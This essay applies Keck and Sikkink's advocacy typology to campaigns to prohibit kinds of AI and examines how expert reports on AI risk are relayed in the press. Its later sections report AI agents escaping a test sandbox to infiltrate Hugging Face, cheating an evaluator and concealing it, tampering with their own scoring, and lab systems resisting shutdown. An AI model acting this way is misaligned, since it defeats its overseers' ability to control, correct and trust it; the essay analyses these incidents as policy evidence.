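# Information, symbolic, leverage and accountability politics in campaigns to prohibit kinds of AI

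## Advocacy networks and the campaigns to prohibit kinds of AI

Information politics, symbolic politics, leverage politics and accountability politics are four tactics that groups with little power of their own use to try to change what governments and companies do. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink named them in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of campaigns on human rights, the environment and violence against women. Information politics means gathering credible facts and getting them quickly to where they will have the most effect. Symbolic politics means using a story, a name or a public act to make a remote problem vivid. Leverage politics means getting a stronger actor to press the target government or company, and accountability politics means holding the target to something it has already promised. Since 2013 a series of campaigns has asked governments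 to prohibit some AI weapons, some uses of AI and, more recently, whole classes of AI system.

Keck and Sikkink wrote about advocacy networks, which are groups and individuals in several countries who share values, exchange information and jointly press governments or companies. A network can include charities, researchers, churches, trade unions, journalists and sympathetic officials. Its members have no military or market power and seldom enough votes to sway a minister, so they rely mostly on facts, stories and contacts.

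In Keck and Sikkink's account, such networks tend to form where people cannot get a hearing from their own government and look for allies abroad to press it from outside, where activists believe that networking will help their cause, and where international conferences bring like-minded people together. Getting a hearing is not the main obstacle for the AI campaigns, which go abroad because the remedy they want is international. ControlAI, a British non-profit, reports that it has briefed over 150 UK parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office, but one friendly government cannot deliver what it wants. PauseAI (2024), a protest group that began in the Netherlands, concedes in its proposal that nobody can expect a country or company to give up a competitive advantage for long while others carry on.

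### The campaigns and their demands

The oldest campaign, Stop Killer Robots, concerns only weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control. A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched it in 2013. Campaigns against general-purpose AI came a decade later. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold in May 2023 to found the group in Utrecht, and its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) traces the group's name to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. ControlAI followed in October 2023, shortly before the first international summit on AI safety, according to its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*.

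Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which they launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 and helped to bring about the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. Faith groups, unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations drafted the declaration over several workshops, according to the institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026).

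Team Human, the newest campaign, works through YouTube. It launched on 3 October 2026 with support from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco. Diario TI (2026) names the three founders and reports that, according to Team Human, the creators took no payment for joining. It adds that the centre separately sponsors videos on AI safety, which the creators must label.

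The campaigns and what each one asks for are these:

| Campaign | Founder or organiser | Year | Target | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots | Coalition of non-governmental organisations | 2013 | Governments | New international law that keeps meaningful human control over the use of force |
| PauseAI | Joep Meindertsma | 2023 | Governments; AI companies through protests | A pause on training the strongest general AI systems until developers can make them safe and democracies can control them |
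| ControlAI | Andrea Miotti | 2023 | Lawmakers, chiefly in the UK and US | A worldwide prohibition on developing superintelligent AI |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | French Center for AI Safety; The Future Society | 2025 | Governments, mainly through the UN | An international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026 |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | 2025 | None named; in practice governments | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports it |
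| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Coalition around the Future of Life Institute | 2026 | US government and AI companies | 33 principles, among them a conditional ban on superintelligence, off-switches for powerful systems and criminal liability for executives over certain grave harms |
| Team Human | Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Drew Spartz | 2026 | Lawmakers in Washington and Brussels | "a global slowdown through international agreements" |

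The newer campaigns overlap a good deal. PauseAI signed the Global Call, and both PauseAI and ControlAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Team Human's website links to the Statement on Superintelligence. The campaigns' demands differ, but the shared names make them easy to mistake for one demand worded several ways.

### Red line, ban, pause and slowdown

A red line forbids a specific use or behaviour of AI in all circumstances. Lines on uses bind people. The organisers of the Global Call give the examples of handing a nuclear launch decision to an AI system, using one for social scoring, and passing one off as a human. Lines on behaviours concern what a system can do, and their examples include copying or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorisation. Anything outside the lines stays legal, including training a much stronger model. The organisers endorse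 no particular line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This makes the call easier to sign, but a willing government has little to enact until somebody writes the list.

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, shows how a company can hold to red lines without asking for a pause. According to the Global Call's organisers, it refused in early 2026 to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons for a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later signed Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 petition by staff of AI companies. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* describes the petition as "not a call to pause AI development".

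Campaigners also disagree about who should set the red lines. The Global Call's organisers cite companies' frontier safety frameworks as red lines already coming into operation. These published policies set out which dangers a developer tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. ControlAI campaigned against such policies in late 2023, arguing that they would let companies keep scaling up without real limits.

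A conditional ban on superintelligence would apply to AI that greatly outperforms humans on essentially all cognitive tasks and would not affect ordinary AI products. It would end once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public consented. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the Statement, calling the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

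The scope of such a ban would depend on how it defined superintelligence. Hardin's release describes superintelligence as outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks. Miotti, in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, describes it as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A superhuman but harmless system would be banned under Hardin's wording but not under Miotti's. However, a regulator using Miotti's wording would have to judge whether a system would be dangerous before anyone had built it.

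Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, supports the ban but does not seem to want AI as a whole to slow down. In the same release he says that "we should rapidly develop powerful AI tools" to cure diseases and solve practical problems, but that we should refuse to build autonomous machines smarter than people.

A pause on training would bite at once. Training is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and PauseAI's proposal of October 2024 would stop it for any general system that met one of three tests:

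- more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model);
- more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training;
- expected capabilities beyond those of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

Developers could go ahead only if they could guarantee safety. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt. A fixed threshold at GPT-4's level would now cover nearly every leading model. PauseAI (2025) removed the comparison with GPT-4 from its headline demand, which now covers "the most powerful general AI systems", so that the threshold rises as the leading models improve.

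PauseAI wants this pause and warns in its proposal that "fully relying on model evaluations", or tests for dangerous behaviour, "is not enough". Red lines on behaviour need such tests to police them, so the group could hardly accept red lines alone, even though it signed the Global Call. The Existential Risk Observatory, another non-profit, combines pauses and red lines differently. Under its *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, training could continue until AI came too close to escaping control, at which point a group of countries including at least the US and China would halt potentially unsafe training.

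A slowdown in AI development need not prohibit anything. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* proposes that the US, China and other major nations agree to slow down together. It also proposes tracking the specialised chips needed for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and setting up a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, favours a slowdown too. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it, and they suggest delaying it until 2040.

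Pacing the Frontier makes a weaker demand still. The petition, as quoted in Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down. Someone could sign it and still think that today's pace is right. Team Human is harder to classify. On its site, it says it demands one thing, a slowdown, but it also joins the call for no smarter-than-human AI until scientists and the public agree.

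### The meetings

A treaty needs a place where governments negotiate, and most of the campaigns have fixed on a run of international meetings:

- the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, UK, in November 2023;
- the AI Seoul Summit, in May 2024;
- the Paris summit, in February 2025;
- the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, India, in February 2026;
- the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, in July 2026.

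The organisers of the Global Call hoped that states would endorse initial red lines in Delhi and that the Geneva meeting would end with a document listing clear and verifiable ones. By the end of 2026, less than three months away as of October, they want either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments opening them.

### The case against prohibition

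The objection that campaigners meet most often is probably that a ban would let rivals take the lead. Each developer gains by racing whatever the others do, though all of them might be better off if everyone slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Shivam adds that governments increasingly treat leadership in AI as a matter of national competitiveness. PauseAI accepts these points and therefore asks for a treaty that every UN member would sign. The dispute is then about whether states could uphold such a treaty.

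The Global Call's organisers respond by citing two precedents. Cold War rivals negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, and a coalition of smaller states and civil society won the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 without the largest military powers. Both precedents have weaknesses. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification body, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. A landmine ban does some good even if the great powers stay out, but a ban on superintelligence would do very little if the US and China ignored it.

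PauseAI thinks it is feasible to verify a pause because a few firms dominate the supply of AI chips, so inspectors could track the chips and visit data centres. But it also expects training costs to keep falling, perhaps until someone can train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars. It therefore suggests considering limits on publishing training methods and on improving hardware, which means a pause would have to control more activities the longer it lasted.

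Some critics who take the dangers seriously still think a pause would backfire. They argue that faster chips would accumulate during the pause, so progress might jump when it ended, and that researchers may need stronger models to learn how to make them safe. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* replies that the pause should also cover relevant hardware, and that regulators could approve certain training runs. Allowing approved runs seems sensible, but it makes the pause more like a licensing system.

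Other opponents think the dangers are speculative but the benefits are real. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), quoted by California Insider, called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". The Global Call's organisers reply that risks which once looked speculative are already appearing, and cite studies of deceptive behaviour and resistance to control. They could now add that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, as AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) reports. This is good evidence that current systems can escape their developers' controls, especially because the company itself disclosed it, but the claim that AI could cause human extinction still depends on arguments about future systems.

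Another complaint is that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Much campaigning is about that harm. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* describes one campaign against training AI on copyrighted work without consent or payment, and another whose viral posts are about deepfakes, the energy use of data centres and lost jobs.

The prohibition campaigns have partly incorporated the complaint into their demands. The Global Call's sample red lines cover children's safety and mass surveillance, and the Pro-Human Declaration puts its clause on superintelligence alongside rules about labelling bots and protecting children. A broader list brings in more people but makes it less clear what they support. Lindsay Nikole, one of the creators behind Team Human, signed a statement calling for a global slowdown of AI and says she did so "to protect the environment".

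## The four tactics defined and told apart

A campaign to prohibit a kind of AI has to influence the people who can prohibit it, and the four tactics are ways of doing so. Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito, in *Building and Sustaining the Ecosystem of Transnational Advocacy*, call the framework of *Activists beyond Borders* a "foundational reference point" for later analyses.

Keck and Sikkink meant the typology for whole campaigns, and they point out that a single campaign can use all four tactics at once. A finer test, which does not come from their book, will usually classify a particular protest or lawsuit by whether it supplies a fact (information), a meaning (symbolic), a penalty (leverage) or the target's own words (accountability).

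### Information politics

Information politics is the ability to produce credible, politically usable information quickly and move it to where it will have the most effect. An act counts as information politics if it gives its audience a fact they lacked. Even an accurate report does little if it comes out after the vote or if only fellow activists read it.

Human rights reporting on Argentina is one of the book's main cases. After the March 1976 coup, the security forces abducted thousands of people, and the government denied holding them. Relatives and local human rights groups collected names and testimony and sent them abroad. London-based Amnesty International sent its own mission late in 1976 and published a report the following year. The generals could intimidate newspapers in Buenos Aires but could not control what foreign legislators read.

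Keck and Sikkink argue that such information has to be both credible and dramatic. A network has little influence apart from its credibility. Officials will check its claims, the target will deny them, and a single invented victim can discredit many real ones. The information also has to be dramatic because officials and newspaper readers receive far more true reports than they can attend to.

These requirements conflict, since checking takes time and the most striking version of a story is often not the most accurate. Networks usually cope by pairing figures on how common an abuse is with one person's account of what it is like. That person has little control over how organisations use her story, and after passing through several of them it may differ a good deal from what she first said.

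Some AI campaigns will find it harder than others to pair facts with testimony. Victims of deepfakes can describe what happened to them. A campaign against superintelligence can cite forecasts and laboratory results, but it has no victims who can testify because the catastrophe it warns about has not happened.

### Symbolic politics

Symbolic politics is the ability to use symbols, actions or stories to make sense of a situation for people who are often far away from it. An act counts as symbolic politics if it gives the situation a meaning. A good symbol changes the minds of people who know the facts but think them normal or nobody's fault.

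In Argentina, the Mothers of the Plaza de Mayo walked in circles in the main square of Buenos Aires, wearing white headscarves, to ask where their missing children were. Their protest made it hard for foreigners to accept the government's description of the missing as subversives, although it added few facts to what Amnesty had published.

Activists can also interpret events they did not plan. Indigenous groups used 1992, the 500th anniversary of Columbus's voyage, to argue about conquest when others had planned celebrations. In the unusually hot summer of 1988, Americans watched the Amazon burn on television. That December, a rancher's son murdered Chico Mendes, who led Brazil's rubber tappers. Keck and Sikkink think a series of events like this often changes minds when a single event would not.

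The boundary between symbolic and information politics is blurred even in Keck and Sikkink's book. In the 1970s campaigners began to say "female genital mutilation" instead of "female circumcision", which broke the comparison with male circumcision and placed the practice among forms of violence against women. Keck and Sikkink discuss this change under information politics. By the test question it is symbolic politics, because doctors and anthropologists already knew the facts and the campaigners changed what those facts meant to everyone else. The term "killer robots" is symbolic politics for the same reason.

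### Leverage politics

Leverage politics is the ability to call on powerful actors where the weaker members of a network have little influence. An act counts as leverage politics if it threatens the target with consequences through somebody stronger than the campaign.

Material leverage ties an issue to money or goods, or sometimes to votes and offices in international bodies. Human rights groups had nothing Argentina's generals needed, but the US Congress controlled military aid. The groups gave legislators evidence, and a ban on that aid took effect in 1978. The US government was also withholding export credits. According to Keck and Sikkink, the generals agreed that year to let the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights inspect the country in return for a US promise to release the credits. The commission published its findings in 1980, so in this case leverage produced new information.

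Moral leverage works through shame. Activists expose a government's conduct to outside scrutiny, assuming that it values the good opinion of others. For example, activists pressed the UN and the Inter-American Commission to condemn Argentina. A condemnation would have damaged the generals' standing without taking any money from them.

Material leverage requires an ally willing to accept some loss, since a government that cuts off aid gives up influence and a customer who cancels a contract has to find another supplier. Moral leverage requires less sacrifice from the ally, but a target that does not care what the audience thinks can ignore it.

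Nearly every prohibition campaign petitions governments, but most of this is not leverage, because leverage needs a third party and a government asked to change its own policy is the target. Asking the British government to press Washington would count, as would asking voters to punish a minister at the next election. *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (Hall, Reiners and colleagues, 2025) describes digital organisations that specialise in this kind of pressure, such as MoveOn in the US and GetUp in Australia. They mobilise their members to press national politicians and do not seek access to international organisations.

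### Accountability politics

Accountability politics is the effort to hold powerful actors to policies or principles that they have already stated. An act counts as accountability politics if it confronts the target with its own words. Activists need a promise and evidence that the target has fallen short of it, so this tactic nearly always depends on earlier information work.

Keck and Sikkink's best example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The Soviet Union signed it largely because it recognised Europe's post-war borders, but the Act, which was not legally binding, also contained human rights provisions. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to record breaches, and a sister organisation, Helsinki Watch, followed in the US. Both groups compared examples of abuse with the text the Soviet government had signed.

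Keck and Sikkink credit the accords with reviving the Soviet human rights movement and giving activists some protection from repression. But in 1978 a court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp, and the Moscow group disbanded in 1982 after the authorities arrested most of its members.

Keck and Sikkink think governments' promises can still be useful to activists, even though governments often make them because promising is easier than acting, and sometimes to make activists go away. A government that has claimed to protect a forest reserve is under pressure to explain a photograph of felled trees there, while one that has said nothing about logging in the reserve can dismiss it. A non-binding summit declaration on AI may therefore help campaigners more than its legal force suggests.

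Accountability politics is close to moral leverage because both work by embarrassment, and Keck and Sikkink include a state's failure to live up to its own claims among the things that moral leverage exposes. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whose standard the activists invoke. Activists use moral leverage when they get a UN body to condemn a surveillance programme as a breach of human rights, and accountability politics when they quote the government's own pledge not to run such a programme. If they get the UN body to quote the pledge, they are using both tactics.

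### Acts that carry two tactics

Many acts use more than one tactic. The main tactic is the one whose removal would leave the act with no force. Any other that is clearly present counts as a second tactic.

| Act | Main tactic | Second tactic, and when to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter by experts | Symbolic politics | Information politics, if the letter publishes new evidence |
| Leaked document | Information politics | Accountability politics, if someone sets it beside a public promise |
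| Hunger strike | Symbolic politics | Moral leverage, if the strikers call on a third party to press the target |
| Consumer boycott | Material leverage | Symbolic politics, if campaigners also give the product a new meaning |
| Lawsuit over a charter | Accountability politics | Material leverage, if the court can order the target to pay or to stop |

The open letter is the most debatable case. It can tell readers something they may not have known, such as that a thousand researchers are worried. But many such letters run to a few sentences and offer no evidence, so they depend almost entirely on the names. The names show that a fear is respectable, which is symbolic politics. Signers can also add leverage if they control something the target needs. The company staff who signed the petition Pacing the Frontier would have used material leverage had they threatened to stop work, but they asked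 the US government for support instead.

A leaked document supplies a fact even if the leaker doesn't want anything banned. Its credibility is open to challenge because the source is often anonymous and the company can say that the document is out of date or incomplete. If the document shows the company breaking its own published policy, the leak alone is still information politics. It becomes accountability politics when somebody publicly compares the document with the policy and asks the company to explain.

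A hunger strike harms the strikers, and its target loses nothing unless other people hold it responsible. Strikers who sit outside a company's office and ask its chief executive to stop are therefore using symbolic politics, although the harm can make the strike look like leverage. If they also ask a parliament or the company's investors to step in, they add moral leverage.

Boycotts fit the definition of leverage less neatly than aid cuts do, because no single shopper is stronger than a large company. But customers together control its revenue, so a public call to stop buying counts as leverage. A campaigner who cancels only her own subscription has not used the tactic. The boycott of Nestlé, which began in the US in 1977 over the marketing of infant formula in poor countries, was also strongly symbolic. A pamphlet a few years earlier had called the product "The Baby Killer".

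A lawsuit over a charter is mainly accountability politics because the case depends on the charter, whereas a negligence suit is only leverage politics because it does not rely on a promise. Whether a campaign can sue depends on the country. Keck and Sikkink note that courts are central to US politics, which gives American groups an opening that most European democracies do not offer.

### When a tactic counts as used

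Each tactic, and each distinct form of it, gets one of three verdicts:

- **Used**: a campaign with a prohibition demand did it publicly, against a named target, with a stated request.
- **Used by others**: only actors without such a demand did it.
- **Untried**: a documented search found no case.

A prohibition demand is a demand that some AI system, capability or use be forbidden, permanently or until a condition is met. PauseAI and Stop Killer Robots clearly make such demands. Team Human does too, but only because it backs a conditional ban as well as a slowdown. Signing Pacing the Frontier does not count as making one, because the petition does not call for a ban.

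Campaigns often ask for smaller steps toward a ban, such as the publication of safety tests, and excluding those requests would leave out much of what the campaigns do.

Because the definition requires a named target, publishing the Statement on Superintelligence, which asks for a prohibition but addresses nobody in particular, is not symbolic politics by itself. It counts once a campaigner takes the statement to a particular government and asks for something. A class of actors such as the UN's member states is specific enough to be a target because its members can act on the request, but "humanity" is too broad.

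A private act still counts as public here if the campaign discloses that it happened and what it asked for. ControlAI's briefings of British parliamentarians count, because the group reports them and its demand is public. But some influence is not disclosed in this way. Hall and colleagues find that human rights advocates have turned from lobbying governments in the UN to the independent experts who interpret treaties, whom they often know from earlier work. These advocates help shape the rules through informal contacts and depend less on public campaigning.

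This kind of insider work does not fit the 1998 typology well, so the verdicts will leave out most of it. Advocates who help to draft a rule may supply facts, but their main contribution is the rule itself. Such work could matter a good deal for AI, because the Global Call's organisers leave the definition of red lines to scientists and diplomats.

"Used by others" includes journalists, investors, rival firms and opponents of a ban. Groups with opposing aims can use the same tactics. Hall and colleagues describe conservative groups that have copied the methods of progressive campaigners, among them CitizenGo, which has 18 million members and campaigns in over a dozen languages. A case in this category shows that the tactic is available in AI politics, but not that a campaign for prohibition could do the same, because an investor who wants better risk management may get a hearing that an activist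 who wants the product banned would not.

"Untried" is the weakest verdict because it rests on finding no cases, and a single documented case overturns it. A documented search records what it looked for, where and up to what date, so that somebody else can repeat it. Even a good search tends to miss small campaigns and those that do not publish in English.

The standard for counting a tactic as "used" is deliberately low. A single protest by a dozen people can meet it, so the verdict doesn't measure how often or how well campaigns have used the tactic.

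### The stages of influence

Results need a separate scale. Keck and Sikkink distinguish five types or stages of influence:

1. **Agenda.** An issue that was not a matter of public debate becomes one, through press coverage, hearings and meetings. Networks promoted the UN's Year of Indigenous Peoples in 1993 for this purpose.
2. **Stated positions.** Governments and international organisations change what they say. Environmental groups did this when they helped to shape the declarations of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro.
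3. **Procedures.** Institutions change how they decide. A campaign against destructive development projects led the World Bank to set up an independent inspection panel.
4. **Policy.** The target, or a stronger actor pressing it, adopts a different policy, as the US did when it cut off military aid to Argentina.
5. **Behaviour.** The conduct that the campaign objected to changes.

For AI, a parliamentary debate about superintelligence would be a first-stage result, and a summit declaration would be a second-stage one. A right for government testers to examine models before release would belong to the third stage, and a statute or treaty to the fourth. A campaign reaches the fifth stage only when a developer refrains from building something. The UN resolution or joint statement that the Global Call's organisers are seeking would be a considerable success for the campaign, at the second or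 third stage.

Keck and Sikkink speak of stages because they think that attention, and then public statements, leave a government more exposed to later demands. Each stage gives activists something to use in the next, and accountability politics in particular has little to work with until someone has made a public statement. The stages tend to come in this order, but a company can change its conduct before any law requires it, and a government can pass a law on an issue few voters have heard of.

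A change in policy may not change behaviour. Keck and Sikkink warn that official timber rules in Sarawak, Malaysia, if nobody enforces them, may be a poor guide to what logging companies do. Nestlé agreed in 1984 to follow an international code on marketing infant formula, and campaigners ended their boycott. They resumed it in 1988, arguing that the company was still breaking the code. The success of a prohibition on superintelligence would be even harder to judge, because it would mean that nobody was developing the technology in data centres that outsiders seldom see.

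The scale also records what changed but not why. Disappearances in Argentina fell sharply from 1978, when foreign pressure was at its height, but by then the security forces had also killed, jailed or driven into exile most of the people they were hunting. Likewise, a developer might halt a training run during a protest because its own systems misbehaved, and the protest might have made no difference. A change that coincides with a campaign is therefore weak evidence that the campaign caused it. Meeting minutes, a leaked email or a later interview in which someone on the target's side gives the campaign as a reason would be much better evidence.

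## Expert reports as campaign evidence

Information politics depends on facts that officials will believe, and campaigns to prohibit kinds of AI can rarely produce such facts themselves. The strongest systems run in their developers' data centres, and testing them takes money, specialist staff and the developer's permission. Campaigners therefore rely heavily on technical assessments by other people.

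### Who writes the reports

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the official assessment that became the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist, chairs the report. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisers, and staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, help run its secretariat. The writers decide the content but make no specific policy recommendations. Its reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and The Future Society, which co-manages the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

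The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel (2026) issued a preliminary report in July under a mandate to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". A brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, followed in September. The mandate covers only non-military AI, so Stop Killer Robots can get little evidence directly from the panel.

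Evaluators study AI systems more directly. METR, a non-profit, measures what the systems can do without human help. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated what had happened inside OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, they found that agents had divided up work, shared discoveries and tried to interfere with their own scoring. An official panel would have struggled to collect this evidence itself. But evaluators usually need the company's cooperation and can examine only what it lets them see.

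Campaigners also write their own reports, where they can make any demand they choose. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and his co-authors, proposes that governments prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Other reports present scenarios, which are more dramatic. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, follows an imaginary AI company month by month to two endings, one of which kills nearly everyone. Its writers said they did not recommend the happier ending as a plan. A scenario helps readers picture a catastrophe that has not happened and so has no victims to testify, but nobody can check it as they would check a test result.

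| Kind of report | Who starts it | Can it include a ban as its demand? | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official assessment | Governments or the UN | No | Slow, general and open to several policies |
| Evaluator's finding | The evaluator, usually with a company's cooperation | Yes, but it rarely does | Narrow, and dependent on access |
| Campaigners' report or scenario | The campaign or its allies | Yes | Officials can dismiss it as advocacy |

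### A warning without a demand

Official assessments help campaigners partly because they recommend no policy. Governments that disagree about regulation can sponsor the same document, and companies can review it without endorsing a law. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, is a member of the UN panel. She probably could not have stayed if the panel had proposed banning her employer's main line of research, and industry could more easily ignore the findings of a panel without people like her.

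So campaigners have to add the demand for a prohibition themselves. The July report found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. Campaigners still have to show that losing control would be very harmful, and that a ban would prevent it better than testing rules or legal liability would. Many people accept the finding but reject one of the other two claims.

The two official bodies also describe the policymaker's position differently. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed. The panel uses the same term, but its summary mentions only the danger that evidence will arrive too late. The panel's version is more helpful to campaigners, and journalists can easily turn it into an instruction to act. The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel*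 (2026) portrays the panel as telling governments that "the moment to act is now".

Bengio signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition, but he also chairs a report that makes no policy recommendations. In *Yoshua Bengio*, Transformer's interview about the report, he said that the slow progress in managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Opponents of a ban may treat his signature as proof of bias. The review process is a reasonable answer, since companies with the opposite interest saw the report before publication.

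Some members of the UN panel are wary of how others use their work. At the launch of the September brief, a reporter asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Barral replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Bengio separated what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the extrapolation. A campaign that quotes the panel to support a forecast of extinction can therefore expect panel members to object.

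### From the brief to the headline

The September brief was relayed several times within a day or so, and its wording changed in the process. Drawing on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on METR's investigation, the panel found that between May and July agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests had bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. It concluded that stopping these agents did not prove that humans would keep control of more capable ones. The panel did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. It reviewed options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power but recommended none.

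1. **The press release.** The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives two readings of the incident. The "default interpretation" is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The graver concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. The release sums this up by saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It also quotes a member of the panel, Qinghua Lu, who says that "we need to adapt existing safeguards".

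2. **The UN's own news service.** Its article, which appears as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), has the whole panel calling for safeguards to be adapted. One member's opinion had become a collective request. The article also replaces the "model of safeguarding" with "current firewalls", which are only one kind of safeguard, and dates the hack of Hugging Face to between May and July. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports; the longer period covers the agents' earlier behaviour inside OpenAI.

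3. **The wires and newspapers.** dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* keeps the concern about training and leaves out the default interpretation. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* has the UN calling for "a comprehensive review of the technology". The panel had asked for no such review, and the UN does not approve its findings.

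4. **A sympathetic outlet.** Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, placed the brief among "growing worldwide calls for regulations on AI". Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* opens with Lu's remark, so readers meet a demand before they meet the finding.

The Common Dreams article does much of what a campaign text would do, although Common Dreams is not a prohibition campaign. Most of the article is accurate. It quotes the brief at length, including a passage on failures of network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, so readers can still interpret the incident as a security failure. The headline is less precise than the article because "OpenAI Cyberattack" could mean that the company attacked somebody on purpose, and "current guardrails" is broader than the panel's phrase.

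The panel wrote in its July report that AI systems "in laboratory settings" had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Rudaw, a Kurdish broadcaster, reported that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down, without mentioning the laboratory. A reader could easily think that a product in daily use had refused to stop. A campaigner who copied the news story would repeat the omission to officials who may have read the original report, which would damage the campaign's credibility.

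Experts can drop caveats even when summarizing other experts' work. The July report cites "one study", probably METR's, which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. METR's headline measure is the length of task, timed by how long skilled people take, that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. The panel's summary leaves out the success rate, and a minister might well assume that a system that can do a day's work does it dependably. The panel does keep another caveat, that agents will "soon" manage tasks of days or weeks only if the trend continues.

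### Were the 2026 incidents engineering failures?

The break-in at Hugging Face is probably the most useful evidence that campaigners against advanced AI have had yet, because it happened outside a laboratory and the developer, OpenAI, admitted it. OpenAI later disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour. According to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had entered three outside organisations' systems during tests. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), observers call the OpenAI case the first real-world instance of a loss of control.

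Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, disagrees. He told Fortune that the rogue agents came from leaky sandboxes, meaning test environments that weren't properly closed (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he's completely deluded’*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, similarly told CBS that engineers built an autonomous system and made mistakes. If this is the whole explanation, the remedy is better containment, and the incidents give very little support to a ban on superintelligence.

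The UN panel accepts that security failed but thinks this explains only part of what happened. Bengio says that control can fail when an AI system has a goal that its developers did not intend, is able to pursue that goal, and is in surroundings that let it. A leaky sandbox accounts only for the surroundings, so it explains how the agents reached the internet but not why they looked for answers there or tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI similarly writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

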